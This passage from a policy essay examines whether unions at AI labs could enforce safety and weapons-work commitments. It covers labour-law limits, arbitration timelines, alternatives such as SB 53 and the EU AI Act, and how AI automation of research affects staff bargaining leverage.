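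These rights are also hard to enforce. Kate Andrias, a professor at Columbia Law School, writes in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) that employers can use legal challenges to delay recognition for months or years, and that the penalties for refusing to bargain in good faith are close to nonexistent. The law also doesn't require an employer to bargain with anyone but its own employees. A union that wanted several labs to slow down together would have to persuade them to negotiate jointly, or win the same clause at each.

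### One demand in four versions

A union might first demand "no contract for autonomous weapons". It could then recast that demand as a right to refuse such work, protection from retaliation for refusing, or advance notice of changes to a job. The table gives the likely legal position of each demand, assuming that the union is recognized and that the British employer has not agreed to widen the scope of bargaining.

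| Demand | Must a British employer negotiate? | Could British staff lawfully strike for it? | Must an American employer bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract for autonomous weapons | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Right to refuse weapons work | No, except perhaps over pay | Probably, if this is the real dispute | Probably |
| No retaliation for refusing | Only where pay is at stake | Probably | Yes |
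| Notice of changed duties | Only where pay or hours change | Probably | Probably |

A union cannot force Google to bargain over the original demand in either country, though Google could accept it voluntarily. In the United States, even a voluntary agreement might run into legal trouble, because section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act bans most agreements in which an employer promises a union to stop doing business with someone else. A clause that prohibited sales to the Pentagon might therefore be illegal, and it would be safer to prohibit a type of product without naming a customer.

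A demand for the right to refuse has a stronger legal basis because it concerns the allocation of work. In Britain, the main danger is that a judge would see it as a cover for the original demand. Google's lawyers would quote the CWU's May statement about Israel and the US military in any injunction hearing. To strike lawfully over the right to refuse, a union would need to ask for it separately, negotiate seriously, and be willing to call off the strike if Google granted the right but kept the contracts. Many of the DeepMind organisers might find that last condition hard to accept.

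If an American union won a clause letting employees refuse certain work, it would protect even someone who acted alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to drive a lorry that he believed had faulty brakes, and his union's agreement allowed drivers to refuse unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that an employee who honestly and reasonably relies on a right in a collective agreement is engaged in concerted activity, even when nobody joins in. The same reasoning should cover an engineer who relied on a clause about autonomous weapons, if the clause defined them clearly enough for her to know when it applied.

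Protection from retaliation is the easiest version of the demand to defend. Discipline is a mandatory subject of bargaining in the United States, and Britain's section 244 lists it by name. A British union could also bring part of the demand within compulsory bargaining by focusing on ratings and bonuses. It might also challenge the clause in DeepMind's research contracts that bans staff for life from disparaging the company. Sofia Liguori made the clause public when she resigned, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend it. A dispute over the clause would plainly concern terms and conditions, and removing it would make it easier for staff to explain publicly why they had refused a project.

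Notice of changed duties is the smallest demand, and Google could grant it without giving up any contract. A clause might require thirty days' warning before a manager moves anyone onto military work. Employers in the United States already have to negotiate something close to this when a business decision affects staff. In Britain, Jet2 had a duty to discuss how early it published rosters, but that would help here only if the new project also changed people's hours or pay. The clause would matter most alongside a right to refuse, because an engineer can't refuse work if she learns its purpose only after delivering it.

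## Could a union contract enforce safety commitments better than other means?

A right to refuse would protect an engineer who objects to weapons work, but it would not stop a lab from releasing a model before testing is finished. Supporters of bargaining think a collective agreement could help with this too. They argue that labs can rewrite their safety commitments, most of which are voluntary, and that staff see breaches first but can do little about them. If a collective agreement included these commitments, the union could take the company to arbitration over a breach and win an order against it.

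There is good evidence that labs weaken or miss their safety commitments. The claim that staff notice first is only partly true, and a union contract is a weaker remedy than it sounds.

### Commitments that labs have weakened or missed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. Anthropic published it in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before its models reached each one. Anthropic committed to pausing if the safeguards were not ready. That commitment still stood in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens with a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

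In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow if other companies don't. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It also argued that if one careful lab paused while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace.

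Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came round to it. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. The promise had always been weaker than many people believed, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but gave the company credit for admitting it.

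Google missed a commitment without changing it. In 2023 and 2024, it and other labs promised governments that they would publish safety information about their important new models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that the documentation would follow when the model became generally available, but members of the public were already using it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promise.

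The third case is still in dispute. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says that policy does not cover loss of control.

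Labs sometimes hold back for safety reasons without a union. OpenAI cancelled a launch in September 2026, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). But management made that decision alone, as Google's management did when it deleted the company's weapons pledge. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026, and staff had no vote on any of them.

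SB 53 has made these commitments less voluntary, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the framework it wrote for the law. Anthropic also treats its scaling policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through other documents. A lab can therefore put its most demanding promises in a document the law does not require it to follow. It can also rewrite the framework it wrote for the law if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

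### Who notices a breach

Outsiders caught both Google and OpenAI. Journalists noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report, and the Midas Project checked the documents OpenAI publishes with each model against its framework. Anybody can see when a lab hasn't published something it promised. Staff are better placed to notice breaches that leave no public trace, such as a manager cutting a test short or a team using an untested model internally for months.

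Companies differ in how much they let staff see. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees receive the company's risk reports in full, and all staff with regular clearance receive lightly redacted copies. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. Fried and Sabin wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (September 2026) that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

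These channels already provide part of what staff might ask a union to win. But the company investigates itself, decides whether the complaint is justified and chooses the correction. It could also abolish the channels next year. Under a collective agreement, the union could take an unresolved complaint to someone management did not choose on its own.

### A risk report clause in practice

Suppose that a union wins the following clause at a lab in the United States, where agreements are easier to enforce than in Britain.

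> The company will not release a new frontier model until it has completed a risk report on that model and given the union a copy.

This goes beyond what Anthropic does now. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release, though it adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

On 1 March 2027 the lab releases a model. The union has its copy of the report, but the chapter on cyberattacks consists of a heading and the words "results to follow". The complaint would probably go like this:

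1. A tester tells her union representative, who files a written grievance. It cites the clause and asks the lab to withdraw the model until the report is complete.
2. Managers reply that the report was complete enough for the people who made the decision, and that the release was only a preview. Meetings with more senior managers change nothing.
3. The union takes the case to arbitration. The two sides choose an arbitrator, often by striking names from a list in turn. The arbitrator has to decide what "release", "new frontier model" and "completed" mean.
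4. If the union wins, the arbitrator orders the lab to finish the report and obey the clause in future. The arbitrator might also order the lab to withdraw the model, if the agreement leaves room for that. Nobody has lost wages, so there is little basis for damages.
5. If the lab ignores the order, the union asks a federal court to enforce it. Courts seldom reconsider whether an arbitrator was right.

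The closest real case comes from journalism, where the PEN Guild represents journalists at the American news organisation POLITICO and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, from 2024, requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect members' duties, and human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. The company then launched two AI products without notice, one that posted live summaries of political events on the homepage and another that wrote policy reports for subscribers. An arbitrator found that both broke the agreement, according to the Washington-Baltimore News Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). After further negotiation, the company agreed to shut down the report writer and not to revive the summaries, the News Guild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI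 tools*.

This is the best evidence that a union contract can take an AI product out of use. But the union filed its grievances in August 2024, and the hearing took place on 11 July 2025, the day Roush (2025) published *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*. The ruling came on 26 November, 15 months after the grievances, and the two sides then spent months negotiating the remedy. At that pace, the imaginary lab would face a hearing in February 2028 and a ruling in June 2028. Between June and September 2026, OpenAI made the three releases that the Midas Project complained about, so the lab would probably have replaced the model several times by 2028.

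Delay would matter less if the union could strike while it waited for a ruling, but winning the clause might prevent that. Most American union contracts include a promise not to strike, and the Supreme Court held in *Lucas Flour* (1962) that, even without one, an agreement to arbitrate a dispute implies a promise not to strike over it. A union can ask a court to keep conditions as they are until the arbitrator rules, but it generally has to show that the ruling would otherwise come too late to matter, and judges grant such orders sparingly.

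The contract's wording would also cause disputes. A lab might argue that a model labelled "experimental", as one of Google's was, or "preview", as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was, had not been released yet. Arbitrators can read clauses narrowly. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025) summarises a dispute at Transdev, whose agreement gave the union president ten days' notice of bulletins on new policies or procedures. Transdev created a new supervisory job without notice, and the arbitrator ruled for the company because a job is neither a policy nor a procedure. Capability thresholds would be even harder to apply, since Anthropic's own scientists could not always say whether a model had crossed one.

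Secrecy is another obstacle. American employers must generally give a union the information it needs to judge a grievance, but this duty has limits. In *Detroit Edison* (1979), a union wanted to see the aptitude tests that a power company had used to choose among its members for promotion. The company feared that the questions would leak and was willing to show them only to a psychologist the union chose. The Supreme Court held that the labour board should not have ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union. A lab would make a similar argument about its tests for biological weapons knowledge, and would have a stronger case. If a grievance concerned a model on a classified network, the arbitrator might need a security clearance.

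Labour arbitrators mostly hear cases about discipline, pay and seniority. The POLITICO arbitrator needed no technical training to compare AI output with the newsroom's own standards, but few arbitrators could judge whether a lab's tests for deceptive behaviour were adequate. The parties could choose a technical expert as arbitrator, but many qualified experts have worked for a lab or hope to.

A union could avoid some of these problems with a tighter clause:

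> The company will not give outsiders access to a model, under any name, until seven days after the union's safety representatives receive a signed risk report covering every test on the agreed list. If they object, a named arbitrator will rule within five working days, and the company will not give access before the ruling.

The arbitrator would now decide only whether the report covered the listed tests, and would rule before the release. A lab would resist this version much more strongly, because it lets staff temporarily block any launch. The report could still be poor, since the lab could run every test badly and sign the result.

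Enforcement could also make reports less honest. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. If the union could use a risk report as evidence in a grievance, lawyers would probably edit it first. This seems a good reason to limit clauses to procedure, such as which tests to run and who sees the results, and to leave the final judgement about risk out of arbitration.

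### Other ways to hold a lab to its word

The table compares a union contract with the alternatives.

| Route | Who can start it | How fast it works | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | The union | Days with an emergency procedure, otherwise often a year or more | Whatever the clause covers, at one lab |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | At the speed of a lawsuit | No release directly, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation |
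| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Probably months | The supply of a model in the EU |
| Whistleblower law | One employee | A day to report, months or years to win a claim | Retaliation, but not a release |
| Company board | The directors | Days | Any release or contract |
| Works council | Elected staff representatives | Before a decision, if management informs them in time | Some workplace changes, but not a release |
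| Employee directors | The directors whom staff elect | At a board meeting | Nothing unless other directors join them |
| Staff group without recognition | Any employee | Hours | Nothing by right |

SB 53 does more to make labs disclose information than to restrict what they do. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so public embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent.

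European law is stronger on paper. Under the AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce the severe risks those models pose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the accompanying code of practice, under which they give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on a new model, normally before it goes on sale. The imaginary clause would require much the same, except that the report would go to the staff instead of a regulator. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers apply only in the EU, so a lab could still release the model elsewhere.

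#### Whistleblowers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. They wanted the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way for staff to reach boards and regulators, encourage open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

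SB 53 already bars retaliation against certain employees who tell the authorities, or managers with power to investigate, about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection against retaliation does not extend to disclosures to the press, and it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a falsified test might therefore not be covered.

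British law protects a broader group. A worker can report a danger to anyone's health or safety if she reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. A contract term that forbids a protected report is void, so DeepMind's lifetime ban on disparagement could not lawfully stop an engineer from making one. The law protects reports to journalists only under stricter conditions.

These laws help one person at a time, usually after her career has suffered. They do not require the lab to change its plans. The employee also has to recognise the danger and prove why the company punished her. A union could help by filing the complaint in its own name and paying for a lawyer.

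#### Boards and elected representatives

A board can stop a release faster than any regulator. OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a release under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the trust must approve it only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous too. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval for every model above a certain capability level.

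However, staff cannot make a board use its power, and a board may stop meeting. According to Lovely, the ethics board that Google promised DeepMind met only once, in 2015.

In parts of Europe, the law entitles staff to elect representatives. A German works council is entitled to information about many company plans, and management needs its consent for certain workplace decisions, such as installing technology that can monitor employees, but not for product launches or the choice of customers. German companies with more than 2,000 employees in the country must also let employees choose half the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and has a tie-breaking vote, so employee directors can see the documents and argue but usually cannot outvote the shareholders' directors if those directors are united. The main boards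 of American labs are outside this system, and seats on a German subsidiary's board would give staff no control over a model that the parent company releases from California.

Britain has a weaker equivalent that lab staff could use without a union. In a company with at least 50 employees, 2% of them, with a minimum of 15 people, can request a formal arrangement for informing and consulting staff. If talks fail, default rules cover the company's economic situation, threats to jobs and major changes in how people work. Management can withhold information that would seriously harm the business. Staff might hear about a reorganisation around a military contract, but probably not about failed safety tests.

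#### Staff groups without recognition

A group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff can form without a ballot, a tribunal or an employer's consent. Such groups can recruit across several labs, admit research leads whom American law might exclude from a bargaining unit, and publish a warning within hours. But no lab has to answer them or show them anything, and they have no contract to enforce.

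Their results so far are modest. More than 600 Google employees asked the company in a letter not to provide AI for classified work, but Google then agreed to provide it, according to Lovely. Meta staff who objected to a scheme that collects data from employees won the option to pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, Tech Policy Press reported. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice are asking for much more, including working groups of non-managers with a say in whether teams use AI at all, but they have no legal means of making Amazon agree.

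### What a contract adds, and where law does better

A contract would help most with dismissals. American employers can generally fire people without giving a reason, whereas union agreements usually require just cause. OPB's *Washington Post ordered to reinstate Black opinion writer* (2026) reported that in August 2026 an arbitrator ordered the newspaper to reinstate the columnist Karen Attiah with back pay. The Post had fired her the previous year over social media posts, and the arbitrator found that it had not shown good and sufficient cause. That case also took about a year, but a late ruling can still give a dismissed employee her job and lost pay back. It does much less for someone trying to stop a launch, because the lab cannot undo months of public use.

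This protection would reach employees whom SB 53 leaves out, and they would not have to prove that a danger was catastrophic. Lovely notes that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against its contract with the Israeli government. Even under a union contract, an arbitrator might well have upheld the dismissals of those who had occupied company offices. British employees can already claim unfair dismissal after a qualifying period, so a contract would add less for DeepMind's London staff.

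A union would also provide a standing right to information. A whistleblower has to discover a danger herself and then take a risk to report it. If the agreement entitled union representatives to every risk report, they would receive the reports routinely and could compare them from one release to the next. They could also notice when a promised document didn't arrive, even if no individual wanted to complain.

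Law is better than a union contract at enforcing any commitment that would slow a lab down, because it also binds the lab's competitors. Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise to pause would apply equally to a pause clause in a contract. If a union won such a clause at only one lab, another lab might just take the lead. Many people at the labs seem to want a common rule. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by staff and executives at rival labs according to Fortune (2026), asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. A public authority can also protect people who aren't represented in contract negotiations, while a union may trade a safety clause for something its members want more.

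A union could ask for a clause in which the lab promises its staff that it will follow the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. The clause would add no new safety duties, so the lab would find it hard to oppose in public. Only the attorney general can now sue over a breach of the framework. With the clause, the union could file a grievance over a missing risk tier the day after a release, without having to persuade a state official to take the case. The lab could still weaken the framework unless the contract also required the union's consent to changes.

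## How much leverage do lab staff have, and will it last?

A union can enforce only what a lab has signed, and neither British nor American law requires a lab to sign a clause on weapons or model releases. Staff who want such a clause have to pressure the lab into agreeing. Much of their leverage comes from a small group of researchers whom labs struggle to replace, and AI is already taking over part of those researchers' work.

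### Where bargaining power comes from

In *Collective Bargaining* (1951), the economist Neil Chamberlain defined a union's bargaining power as the employer's cost of disagreeing with the union's terms relative to its cost of agreeing. Pilots can ground an airline within hours, so they can often win a pay rise. They would fail if they demanded that the airline close half its routes, because that would cost it more than the strike.

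Lab staff's leverage depends heavily on how soon a strike would disrupt the lab. Software keeps running for a while without its engineers. The New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technology staff, held a well-organised strike on Election Day in 2024 but failed to disrupt operations, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Sofia Liguori, the researcher who resigned from DeepMind, expects a strike to hurt a lab more. She told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that the labs "cannot afford strikes". She may be right about a long strike, but the Times case suggests that a lab could get through the first few days without much trouble. Lost research would hurt the lab later, because competitors could win its customers while a new model was delayed.

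Staff leverage also depends on whether the lab could find replacements. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, which a venture capitalist wrote in early 2025, repeats an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but standout researchers were getting packages of $5 million a year or more, and the doctorates that labs look for take years to earn. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that leading labs were still struggling to keep such people, even with enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources.

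Most technology workers have had the opposite experience. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise the industry, told Jacobin that employers turned against their staff around 2022, when rising interest rates made them less willing to spend on salaries and perks. Companies then laid people off, targeting AI ethics teams among others. Both accounts are probably accurate. A lab employs a few people whom its competitors would hire immediately and many more who would have to look for work in a poor market, and both groups could be in the same bargaining unit.

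### Would scarce researchers need the law?

In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (November 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that top researchers are so scarce that labs would negotiate with their union even if the law did not require it. If he is right, much of the law on bargaining would not matter, because a lab that feared losing its best people would have to discuss whatever they cared about, including which customers it serves. It would also have to deal with research leads whom American law might exclude from a bargaining unit.

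A union would also give worried staff an alternative to resigning. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander disputes the view that safety-minded employees of careful labs should quit, whatever their role. A researcher who quits loses most of her influence over the lab. A union tries to win concessions by threatening many departures before anyone has left.

The evidence from DeepMind so far does not favour Alexander's prediction. Google could have recognised the unions in May 2026 but declined, although Steinhorn reports that its human resources team worries a great deal about losing researchers and that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. But the unions had only asked for recognition, and it would be a fairer test if several dozen senior Gemini researchers announced a date when they would stop work.

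Management's most likely reply is that a competitor will do the work instead. Steinhorn (2026), in *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?*, discusses Alexander's answer that unions at enough labs could refuse the work together. She also sees limits to this, because not every researcher cares enough about the public consequences to stop building something, and a company might find someone less troubled to build it.

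The law also makes coordination harder. Britain gives unions no immunity for sympathy strikes, so the London staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would need a separate dispute and ballot at each company, though the unions could arrange for the strikes to coincide. In the United States, employers may permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mackay Radio* (1938). This is a serious threat to ordinary engineers, especially those whose visas depend on their jobs, but a small one to researchers whom nobody can replace.

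### OpenAI in November 2023

The best evidence that staff can make a lab reverse a decision comes from OpenAI, which had no union. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Greg Brockman, the president, resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit.

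On Monday the staff sent the board a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", The Guardian reported. The signatories said they might resign and join Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The threat was plausible because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, according to the letter as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*.

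About 500 OpenAI employees initially signed the letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, but three directors still refused to resign, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman and now apologised for it.

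The board gave way late on Tuesday, less than two days after the letter appeared, and Altman was back as chief executive by Wednesday. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board, and Altman and Brockman did not return to it. Altman also accepted an internal investigation. It concluded the following March that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he then rejoined the board.

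People still disagree about why so many signed. Some surely did so out of loyalty, or anger at directors who had explained so little. Money could also explain it. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been leading a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let employees turn their shares into cash. Altman's removal put the sale at risk, so employees with shares to sell had reason to sign whatever they thought of him. The sale went ahead after his return.

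Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave a third explanation in 2024, saying that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The speed of the signing fits this, since anyone who had not signed after 700 colleagues did would have stood out, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people needed a few hours to read the letter. Nobody can now separate the motives, because signing served all of them. Some employees may never have meant to leave. Business Insider later quoted staff who said that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft and that the threat had been something of a bluff.

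OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated within days by threatening to move to Microsoft, without a ballot, a tribunal or a contract. But several top managers signed the staff's letter, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors were pressing for the same outcome. The chief executive would oppose a campaign against a military contract, investors probably would too, and another company would be unlikely to offer the whole workforce new jobs. The people with the final say could also be harder to sway. Steinhorn notes that Anthropic's seven founders can now vote as a bloc with 50.1% of the votes.

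In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that such efforts did not stop the latest deals. The letter had more signatories than the 2023 one, but they were a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and management faced few consequences for ignoring them.

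Mass resignation has one legal advantage over a strike because employees who leave with proper notice don't break their contracts, even if their reason for leaving isn't an employment matter. Some people who doubt that a union could work have therefore proposed a standing pledge. Staff would sign in confidence, a third party would tell the lab how many had signed, and the signatories would all resign if the lab crossed a stated line. The line would be hard to choose. Few people would give up their jobs over a minor breach, so the lab wouldn't believe a threat to do so, but by the time of a major breach, resignations might be too late to help. The lab could also look for ways to continue its plans without technically crossing the line.

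### When a lab would yield

An example with invented figures shows how these costs interact. Suppose a bargaining unit of 1,000 people includes 40 researchers whom the lab could not quickly replace. The union wants the lab to give up a $600 million military contract, which would earn it $150 million in profit. If all 40 researchers stop work for a month, the next model comes out a month late and the lab loses $250 million in profit. If the other 960 also stop, managers can cover for them for a month at little cost.

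The expected cost of refusing is the chance of the strike happening, multiplied by the length of the delay in months and by $250 million. The lab should yield when that exceeds the cost of yielding.

| Situation | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of giving way | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 are certain to stop for a month | $250 million | $150 million | Yields |
| Management sees a 50% chance that they will | $125 million | $150 million | Refuses |
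| Only 20 stop, so the delay is half a month | $125 million | $150 million | Refuses |
| All 40 stop, but dropping the contract also loses other government work | $250 million | $350 million | Refuses |
| The same, but the strike lasts two months | $500 million | $350 million | Yields |

With these numbers, the lab yields only if it thinks the chance of a full strike is above 60%. If everyone knows a strike will happen, at least 25 of the 40 scarce researchers have to join it for the lab to yield. A union with 900 enthusiastic members and only ten of those researchers would win its ballot easily, but its strike would have too few of them to succeed.

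The fourth row reflects a 2026 dispute in which Anthropic refused a Pentagon deal that lacked guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration labelled it a supply chain risk. According to Lovely, the government had previously used that label only for companies tied to US adversaries. A lab under staff pressure to drop a defence contract therefore has to consider how the government might respond, as well as the lost profit.

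Management could also avoid the choice by paying the 40 researchers to keep working. A bonus of $3 million each would cost $120 million, which is less than the profit from the contract. Google did something similar when DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017. It raised salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed, according to Lovely, who cites the New York Times. Union recognition would make this harder, because British and American law both restrict offers that bypass a recognised union during negotiations. Limiting such offers may be one of the more valuable things a union could do for people who are already well paid.

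Meeting safety demands can cost a lab much more than giving up one contract. Suppose the union wants four more weeks of testing before each of the lab's three major releases a year. Agreeing would add about three months of delay a year and cost $750 million, three times as much as enduring a one-month strike. The cost would be lower if competitors accepted the same clause, since much of it comes from losing business to them.

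Lovely similarly thinks staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign with the Pentagon, but he doesn't expect them to divert the labs from their main goal of building AI that can replace human workers.

### What automation changes

Labs are getting closer to that aim in their own work. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

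These figures do not necessarily mean that staff have lost leverage. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line, and in the third quarter each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. One engineer's absence could therefore hold up more work than before. Her leverage depends on whether someone else can supervise the AI in her place. For routine software, a manager or a colleague from another team probably could, but a substitute is harder to find when her job is to decide which experiment is worth running next.

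In the worked example, if AI agents could do 26% of the 40 researchers' work during a strike, the delay would shrink to about three weeks and cost $185 million, and the lab would still give up the contract. At 40%, the delay would cost $150 million, the same as the profit from the contract. If the agents could do more than that, the lab would wait out the strike. People supervised the work behind Anthropic's 26% figure, so it does not measure what Claude could do without the researchers. But the share rose from almost nothing in six months, so a union could lose its advantage between winning recognition and finishing its first round of bargaining.

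Lovely argued in May 2026 that staff power was close to its peak. He reasoned that once AI can do AI research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive workers with computer chips. Some people were then predicting this by the end of 2026, but he thought it would take longer. The DeepMind organisers are in a hurry because they also expect AI to weaken staff power.

In early 2025, Brookings published the opposite forecast, that AI talent will only gain power as the technology improves. People still did nearly all the research then, and the forecast assumes that people, rather than AI, will keep advancing the frontier. The fierce competition for researchers in August 2026 is better evidence that they remain hard to replace. However, it shows only what researchers are worth to a lab now, and a lab that expected to automate research within two years might still pay very large sums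 for the people who could get it there first.

Lovely is probably right about a bargaining unit as a whole, since most of its members do work that AI is taking over quickly, but he may be too early about the few dozen at the top. Their individual bargaining power could keep rising for a while even as the union's falls, which would give them less reason to join it. The lost influence would not simply pass to the AI systems, either. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) argues that AIs will find it harder than people to develop leverage, even when they are just as important to a company.

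### Whether a contract would outlast the leverage

Staff who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to get promises in writing while they still can. American collective agreements commonly last about three years. After one expires, the employer must generally keep terms on mandatory subjects in place until the two sides reach a new agreement or a genuine deadlock, but it can drop terms on permissive subjects. A weapons clause signed in 2027 could therefore lapse in 2030, when the staff might be unable to win it back, though a right to refuse would probably survive a little longer.

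British agreements often have no end date, but an employer can usually withdraw from one by giving notice. It can also end voluntary recognition of a union, whereas recognition ordered by the tribunal is generally secure for three years. Terms that have become part of employees' own contracts last longer. In *Robertson v British Gas* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that meter readers were still entitled to a bonus after the company ended the collective agreement that provided for it. An engineer's right to refuse military projects could survive in the same way.

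An engineer's right to refuse to adapt a model for targeting would mean little once AI agents could do the work, because the lab would no longer need her to agree. A contract clause limiting what the lab may sell would still apply, whether engineers or agents did the work.

In 1960, before container shipping eliminated most of its members' jobs, the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast accepted new cargo-handling methods in return for protection against layoffs and a fund worth $29 million over five and a half years. The union stayed powerful after the jobs went because ships still had to use the ports and the ports still needed some of its members. By contrast, a lab that had automated its research might need very few people, and they could work from almost anywhere.

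A union that expected to shrink could try to give an outsider the right to enforce its agreement. English law lets a contract give this right to a named outsider, so a legally binding agreement could let a charity sue over a broken weapons clause even after the research staff had gone. Google would have little reason to sign such an agreement unless its researchers could still do it serious harm by leaving.

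## Would a union veto keep AI out of weapons?

Suppose that Google's researchers won a veto over weapons work while they were still hard to replace, and that the company honoured it. Google would keep Gemini out of any military contract the staff rejected, but the armed forces could still buy a similar model from another company, so the veto could change very little on the battlefield. Two cases show how much difference one company's refusal makes. In 2018 Google's staff got the company to leave a Pentagon project, and in 2026 Anthropic's management refused the Pentagon's terms for using its model, Claude.

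### From Project Maven to the classified deals

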